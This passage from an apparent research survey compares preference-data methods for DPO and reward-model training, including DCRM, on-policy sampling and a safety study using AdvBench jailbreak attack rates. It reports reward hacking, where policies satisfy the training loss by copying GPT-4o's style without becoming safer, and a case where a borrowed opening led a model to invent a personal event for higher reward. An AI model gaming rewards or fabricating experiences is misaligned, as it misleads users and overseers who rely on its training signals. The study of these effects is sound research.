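On objective questions, people without language-model tools matched the gold labels only slightly more often than language models alone (81% compared with 75%). Language models guided by similar human-checked examples matched them 93% of the time, though the gold labels came from people who used language-model tools, which may favour this method. Still, the results suggest that a team can combine human and machine judgement rather than choose between them.

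Better reward models also led to better policies. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning and averaged its scores on four tests of open-ended answers. The SFT model scored 33.2. Training with an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size lowered the score to 31.6. Training with the new one raised it to 40.9, slightly above the official Instruct model's 40.2.

Accurate reward models also make it safer to reverse labels. People agreed with 92% of the reversals suggested by the two reward models from the curation process. With the earlier Skywork model as the filter, they agreed with 57%, so nearly half of its reversals would have introduced errors. The team trained an experimental reward model on the 26 million curated pairs plus reversed pairs from the 14 million it had set aside. Its average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The team did not check the reversed pairs closely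 and warns that some may be noisy.

### Keeping the pairs that other filters remove

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, take almost the opposite approach to UltraMix. They use a DPO-trained model and its reference model to calculate the implicit reward of both responses in every pair. They then subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's and keep the pairs with the smallest results. The model that scores the pairs can differ from the one later trained on them.

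Their argument is that DPO gives small-gap pairs more weight, as the selection methods for unlabelled pairs also assume. But they rank gaps by their signed value, so a large negative gap counts as smaller than a gap of zero. Four invented pairs show the effect:

| Implicit-reward gap | Weight in the DPO update | Position in the ranking | Does the scoring model agree with the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
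| −3.0 | 0.95 | 1 | No |
| −0.3 | 0.57 | 2 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 3 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | 4 | Yes |

The method first selects the pairs in which the scoring model rates the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. If the model scores the rejected response higher in a quarter of pairs, as FsfairX did in the general datasets, then all of the pairs in the lowest 10% have negative gaps. UltraMix's reward-order filter would remove all of these pairs if its scorer also rated their rejected responses higher. Qi and colleagues themselves call negative gaps undesirable, and their theoretical argument assumes that well-labelled pairs have gaps of zero or more.

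The reported results are nevertheless good on four datasets, one labelled by people and three synthetic. With 10% of the data, the method consistently beat five other selection methods, both for training reward models and for DPO. It also beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. Keeping 10–15% of the data worked best.

Label accuracy could explain why both approaches succeed. In the calculation above, with 90% of labels right, three quarters of the disputed pairs were labeled correctly. Such pairs can teach a model something that the scoring model had not learned. If 30% of the labels were wrong and the scorer were still right on 75% of pairs, only 44% of the disputed pairs would be labeled correctly, and training on them would do more harm than good. SeRA, which keeps pairs with wide margins, did well in this kind of situation, after Ko and colleagues had reversed 20% or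 40% of the labels.

Yang and colleagues could favour small margins more safely because a judge labelled their pairs after selection. A curator selecting from an existing dataset has to rely on its labels. Before keeping the pairs with the smallest margins, it would be sensible to have a reliable judge check a sample of those with negative margins.

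## Sampled and self-labelled data compared with curated mixtures

Few experiments directly show which of these kinds of data trains the best model, because most change several things at once.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A test of the data alone would use the same starting model, prompts, number of pairs, judge and amount of tuning for every kind of data. The number of responses each pair is chosen from also matters. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best and worst of five responses are 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. Sampled pairs can therefore beat existing pairs just because the judge had more responses to choose from.

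Each comparison in the earlier sections breaks at least one of these conditions. When Kim and colleagues compared SPA with Zephyr, both the responses and the labels differed. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the existing and sampled pairs differed in prompts, labeller and number of pairs per prompt. Djuhera and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, but their largest dataset was about 25 times the size of the smallest.

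Neither these studies nor the newer ones below directly compare self-labelled pairs, rejection-sampled pairs and a curated mixture. Kim and colleagues came closest, using one SFT model and UltraFeedback prompts. Self-labelled pairs gave the best length-controlled win rate, while PairRM's labels and the existing pairs gave almost equal rates. But they sampled only two responses per prompt, so PairRM could label the pair but not select it from a larger set, and they used UltraFeedback, a single dataset, rather than a mixture.

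### DCRM and three kinds of dataset

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, varied both the source of the responses and the rule for labelling them. They built three kinds of dataset from UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts:

- **Same model, reward-model labels.** One model writes five responses, and the reward model ArmoRM picks the best and the worst.
- **Different models, reward-model labels.** Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B write one response each, and ArmoRM picks the better one.
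- **Different models, fixed preference.** The pairs are the same, but Gemma's response is always the chosen one, because Gemma is the stronger model overall.

Their idea is that the two responses in a pair should differ in quality and in as little else as possible. The distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) measures this:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

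Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator is zero when the rewards are equal and negative when the reward model scores the rejected response higher.

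Suppose one pair has a reward margin of 0.04, an edit distance of 450 and a log-probability difference of 50. Its DCRM is 0.0100/501, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. A second pair has a smaller margin of 0.03, but also a smaller edit distance of 250 and a smaller log-probability difference of 20. Its DCRM is 0.0075/271, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the second pair ranks higher.

The DCRM formula depends on the scale of the rewards. ArmoRM's average margins in these datasets are between 0.01 and 0.04, and in that range the numerator is almost exactly a quarter of the margin. With a reward model whose margins were several points, the numerator would level off. Doubling the margin from 3 to 6 would raise the numerator by only 10%, so DCRM would mostly favour the most similar responses. A team using such a reward model would have to rescale its scores first.

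The table gives each dataset's average DCRM, in units of 10⁻⁵, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval after DPO, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Training pairs | DCRM, Llama 2 7B Chat | Win rate | DCRM, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 12.57% | – | 14.15% |
| The model's own samples | 4.54 | 22.36% | 7.53 | 22.80% |
| Gemma's samples | 2.87 | 15.89% | 3.15 | 24.57% |
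| Mistral's samples | 1.59 | 15.49% | 1.68 | 19.43% |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward-model labels | 1.13 | 14.13% | 1.17 | 20.01% |
| Gemma over Mistral, fixed preference | 0.43 | 13.26% | 0.44 | 10.31% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels. ArmoRM scored Mistral's response higher in roughly 30% of the pairs. Ignoring those scores and using a fixed preference lowered the result by 0.9 points on Llama 2 and 9.7 on Llama 3.2. With the fixed preference, the models fell below their starting point on six of eight scores, four for each model (the two AlpacaEval win rates, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard).

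That seems to count against the fixed preference in the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 recipes. But the large Qwen model in those recipes should beat the small one far more often than 70% of the time. Gemma and Mistral also differ in style. For example, Huang and Goyal found more emojis in the chosen responses, and saw such differences in the trained models' answers too.

### How well DCRM predicts results

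Across the models that Huang and Goyal trained, a dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate. The correlation was −0.55 for the log-probability difference alone, −0.51 for edit distance and 0.43 for the reward margin. DCRM accounts for about 35% of the variation in the gains, and the log-probability difference, which needs no reward model, accounts for 30%. One exception is that Gemma's samples produced a better model than Llama 3.2's own samples, despite having less than half the DCRM. Huang and Goyal note that the relation flattens above a DCRM of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵.

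Their method, best-of-N² pairing, compares every possible pair of responses from an existing pool and keeps the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the widest reward gap.

| Pool of responses | Llama 2: usual pairs | Llama 2: best-of-N² | Llama 3.2: usual pairs | Llama 3.2: best-of-N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 22.36% | 22.41% | 22.80% | 24.77% |
| Mistral's | 15.49% | 17.42% | 19.43% | 21.73% |
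| Gemma's and Mistral's | 14.13% | 16.82% | 20.01% | 24.53% |

Best-of-N² helped most with mixed sources, but Huang and Goyal acknowledge that the comparison there is uneven, because the usual mixed pairs came from one response per model while best-of-N² could choose among several. With that larger pool, mixed pairs did almost as well as Llama 3.2's own samples, so part of the own samples' lead in the first table came from having more responses to choose from. On Llama 2, mixed pairs were still more than 5 points behind.

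The selection formula was tested with one part removed at a time. On Llama 2's own samples, removing the reward margin cut the win rate from 22.41% to 14.81%, because the method then picked the two most similar responses regardless of quality. Removing edit distance raised the win rate to 24.04% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 16.07% to 14.61%.

To see what the models learned, Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o mini for the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs. In pairs of Llama 2's own samples, 42% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality such as helpfulness or truthfulness, compared with 36% with the fixed preference. Even in the better dataset, most of the differences between chosen and rejected responses were therefore irrelevant or favoured the rejected response. When they compared each model's answers before and after training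 in the same way, the shares were 30% and 19%.

### Safety and the source of the responses

The data source affects safety much more. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven versions of a dataset. All versions had the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related preference pairs. Before DPO, they trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples.

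They tested the resulting models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set for testing whether a model's safety training can be bypassed. GPT-4o rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5. In the table, "A over B" means that A is always the chosen response. The last column averages the six models.

| Training pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
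|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own best and worst, reward model | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, reward model | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
| Best and worst from the 6 small models, reward model | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o over own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
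| Larger model over own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
| Human-chosen response over own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |

The model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. Some of the differences, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen 2, are too small to mean much on 100 requests, but the consistency across models is persuasive. A second experiment, with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, supported the same conclusion.

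Wang, Chen and colleagues blame reward hacking. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the models stayed unsafe. A simple linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's chosen responses from the policy's rejected ones almost perfectly. They conclude that a policy can satisfy the loss by imitating GPT-4o's style, without learning what makes an answer safe. When the policy wrote both the chosen and rejected responses, it could not do this, and the loss fell slowly. Across all the datasets, attack rates were lowest when the classifier found chosen and rejected responses moderately hard to separate.

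They could not identify the feature that the models exploited. For Llama 2, they used pairs of human-chosen responses and the model's own responses, and the attack rate was initially 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths, 60% after they then removed formatting marks, and 53% after they then kept only pairs with equally relevant responses.

The table suggests a somewhat different reading from the paper's title. The human-labelled pairs and both mixed pools also contain responses from several models, yet their rates are about half those in the last three rows. The last three rows differ in that the policy's own response is always the rejected one, whatever it contains. After SFT on 50,000 safety examples, that response may often have been a good refusal, and DPO would then have made refusals less likely. A reward model would have labelled many of those pairs the other way round.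 Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a version of the GPT-4o pairs with reward-model labels, which could test this, but they leave it out of their main results.

The ranking also changes under a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. Training on responses from the pool of 11 models gave the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate for every model tested, averaging 36%, compared with 54% for training on the model's own responses. Models trained on their own responses apparently often avoided harm without using a standard refusal. The study did not test whether any of the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

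The source of the responses seemed to make little difference to general ability. With UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five multiple-choice benchmarks varied by at most 2 points between datasets. But on TruthfulQA, one of the five, all six models scored 4 to 11 points higher when trained on pairs with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones than when trained on pairs of their own responses. These models were trained on different prompts from those in the safety test, so the results cannot show whether the safest models kept their general ability.

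### Which tasks favour the model's own samples

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, kept the algorithm, prompts and number of pairs the same and compared UltraFeedback's existing responses with the model's own. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the responses. They broke down Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate by type of request:

| Type of request | Own samples compared with existing pairs |
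|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Mathematics | +5.7 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

They argue that a model's own samples help where an answer is right or wrong, and that existing pairs help where people's tastes differ, because many models wrote the responses in those pairs. Answer length did not explain the pattern. But each category contains only part of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. With 100 instructions, a win rate near 28% has a sampling error of up to 4.5 points, so the two losses could be due to chance. Over all the instructions, the win rates were almost equal, at 27.3% for own samples and 27.9% for existing pairs.

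SPA also trains on the model's own samples, but its mathematics score fell, so the advantage in mathematics probably depends on a judge that can recognise a correct solution.

### The starting model matters more than the task

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* trained each model for two rounds, in every combination of existing pairs and own samples. The prompts and the existing responses came from UltraFeedback. PairRM relabelled the existing pairs and labelled the new ones, so this study holds the judge fixed as well. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

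| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr's SFT model, 7B | Phi-2, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59% | 8.12% | 5.81% |
| Existing pairs | 27.73% | 20.77% | 5.97% |
| Own samples | 34.04% | 13.70% | 4.21% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.83% | 23.77% | 6.44% |
| Existing, then own | 40.57% | 33.28% | 4.92% |
| Own, then existing | 36.36% | 22.22% | 5.73% |
| Own, then own | 44.52% | 19.16% | 5.55% |

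Llama, which had already gone through its developer's preference training, learned more from its own samples than from existing pairs in every round. Phi-2, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B learned more from existing pairs throughout. Zephyr's SFT model learned more from existing pairs at first, but more from its own samples once it had trained on the existing pairs.

The proposed explanation is that a weak model rarely writes good responses, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere, and that high-quality samples help it more once it can write good responses. According to a related theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, DPO cannot raise the probability of an excellent response that appears in no pair. Shared parameters make the theorem too strict for real networks, but sampling from a weak policy will still supply few excellent responses.

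The study also offers a test for choosing the data that needs only four responses per prompt. The judge compares each of two responses from the model with each of two existing responses. If the model's own responses win more than half of these comparisons, the model is trained on its own samples. Otherwise, it is trained on the existing pairs. The paper's formula for the score appears to be inverted, since its results only make sense as the share of wins for the model's own responses. That share was 62% for Llama, 40% for Zephyr's SFT model and 23% for Phi-2. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after a round of training on existing pairs. Over five models with three starting points each, the test identified the better data in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own samples, where the share was 58% but existing pairs still helped more.

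In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar split when a much stronger model supplied the off-policy pairs. They sampled five responses per prompt, either from the policy or from Qwen 2.5 72B, and used ArmoRM to pick the best and the worst. Qwen's pairs were clearly better for a lightly trained Mistral model. For models that had already gone through full post-training, the policy's own samples were slightly better, with 48.1% against 46.9% on Llama 3 8B Instruct and 68.4% against 65.8% on Gemma 2 9B. These gaps are far smaller than the gap between own samples and UltraFeedback pairs for Llama. An outside source therefore seems to do little harm if a single strong model writes both responses and a judge labels them. The choice of outside model still matters, since Gemma reached only 57.2% with pairs from Athene 70B.

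None of these comparisons varies the quality of the judge, so the evidence on its effect is indirect. Better labels helped with the policy's own samples in Lin and colleagues' test of implicit and explicit rewards, and with other models' responses when Huang and Goyal replaced the fixed preference with ArmoRM's verdicts. It is still unclear whether a weak judge does more harm to on-policy or off-policy pairs. All of these controlled comparisons date from 2025 and trained policies that were released in 2024 or earlier and have at most 9 billion parameters.

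### Combining existing pairs with new samples

The two-round results suggest that a lightly trained model does best when trained on existing pairs first and its own samples second. Zephyr's SFT model scored 9.5 points higher with that order than with two rounds of existing pairs, and 14.1 points higher than with two rounds of its own samples. The reverse order gained much less. Llama 3 8B Instruct, however, scored 4 points lower when it started with existing pairs than when it used its own samples in both rounds.

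Training on existing pairs and then on the model's own samples can also fail. When the researchers replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another loss for preference pairs, Llama fell to 12.66% after this sequence, about half its starting rate. They saw no such collapse with DPO.

Another option is to train on both kinds of data at once. Li and Khashabi drew from the two sources with equal probability while keeping the total number of pairs the same.

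| Starting model and dataset | Existing pairs | Own samples | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.23% | 15.17% | 20.64% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.74% | 15.26% | 21.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.87% | 27.28% | 29.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.81% | 25.09% | 29.12% |

The mix beat both single sources in all four runs. The paper reports an average gain of 6.03 points over the two sources, but that figure matches the Tulu runs alone. The average gain over all four runs is about 4.5 points. An equal split did better than the other ratios tested, and keeping only the 40% of existing pairs with the highest total reward improved the result further. Trying to get more variety from the policy alone, by raising the sampling temperature or asking the model for different answers, lowered response quality and gave worse models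 than the mix.

The best share of new samples may depend on the existing data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found no further gain beyond 10% on-policy pairs, but it used a different rule to replace pairs and never tested an equal split, so the two results do not conflict.

Wang, Li and colleagues combined the sources within a single response. A stronger model wrote the first few tokens (2, 4 or 8 in the main experiments), and the policy continued from there. They had found that the reward of a response's first 100 tokens correlates strongly with the reward of the whole (0.81), so a better opening should lead to a better answer. Because the policy wrote almost all of the text, the responses stayed close to what it would normally produce. On a scale where the policy's own samples usually score above 0.9 and other models' responses below 0.6, the combined responses scored about 0.9.

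With DPO, this raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 48.1% with its own samples to 50.6%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 68.4% to 71.9%. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the researchers searched over learning rates and opening lengths for their own method but used recommended settings for the baseline. A higher reward also doesn't always mean a better answer. In one example, the policy alone declined a request for a specific event. When given the borrowed opening "A few years ago", it described an event in detail and earned a higher reward, but the event was made up if the prompt asked for a personal experience.

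None of these experiments trains a model on a large curated mixture such as UltraMix and then adds on-policy rounds. The closest evidence is that training on UltraFeedback and then on the model's own samples produced a gain, and that the Tulu 3 developers found on-policy responses improved their mixture. The test of how often a model's own responses beat existing ones would suit this recipe, because a team could repeat it during training and start the on-policy rounds once the model's responses beat those in the mixture.

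### The methods side by side

The figures below come from different models and benchmarks, so comparing them does not show which method is better. "No new labels" applies only if the team already has a suitable reward model. Gains are in points of win rate unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Method | Labels needed | Responses sampled per prompt | Judge | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
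| Choosing which responses to judge (AEPO) | One comparison per prompt | Up to 128 | People in principle, a reward model in the tests | +3.2 over random pairs (Jinnai and Honda) | No test with human judges |
| Spread Preference Annotation | About 2,000 pairs | 2 | The policy | +3.6 over Zephyr (Kim and colleagues) | Reinforces its own errors and lengthens answers |
| DICE | A full labelled dataset | 16 | The policy, with a length penalty | +8.0 on Zephyr (Chen and colleagues) | No steady gain after three rounds |
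| Best and worst of N | No new labels | 5 to 20 | Reward model | +21.5 with five samples (Xiao and colleagues) | Copies the reward model's errors |
| Statistical rejection sampling | No new labels | 64 | Reward model | 48% of human votes on summaries (Liu and colleagues) | Little better than a tournament among the same samples |
| Curated mixture (UltraMix) | No new labels | None | Existing labels, with a reward model as filter | +2.1 benchmark points over TuluDPO (Djuhera and colleagues) | Mostly off-policy |
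| Strong model over weak model | None | 1 from each model | None | Matched Tulu 3 (Geng and colleagues) | Teaches differences in style as well as quality |
| Existing pairs, then own samples | No new labels | At least 2 | Reward model | +9.5 over existing pairs twice (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*) | Worse than own samples alone for a well-trained model |
| Equal mix of existing pairs and own samples | No new labels | Several | Reward model | +5.5 over own samples alone (Li and Khashabi) | Smaller gain on a stronger starting model |
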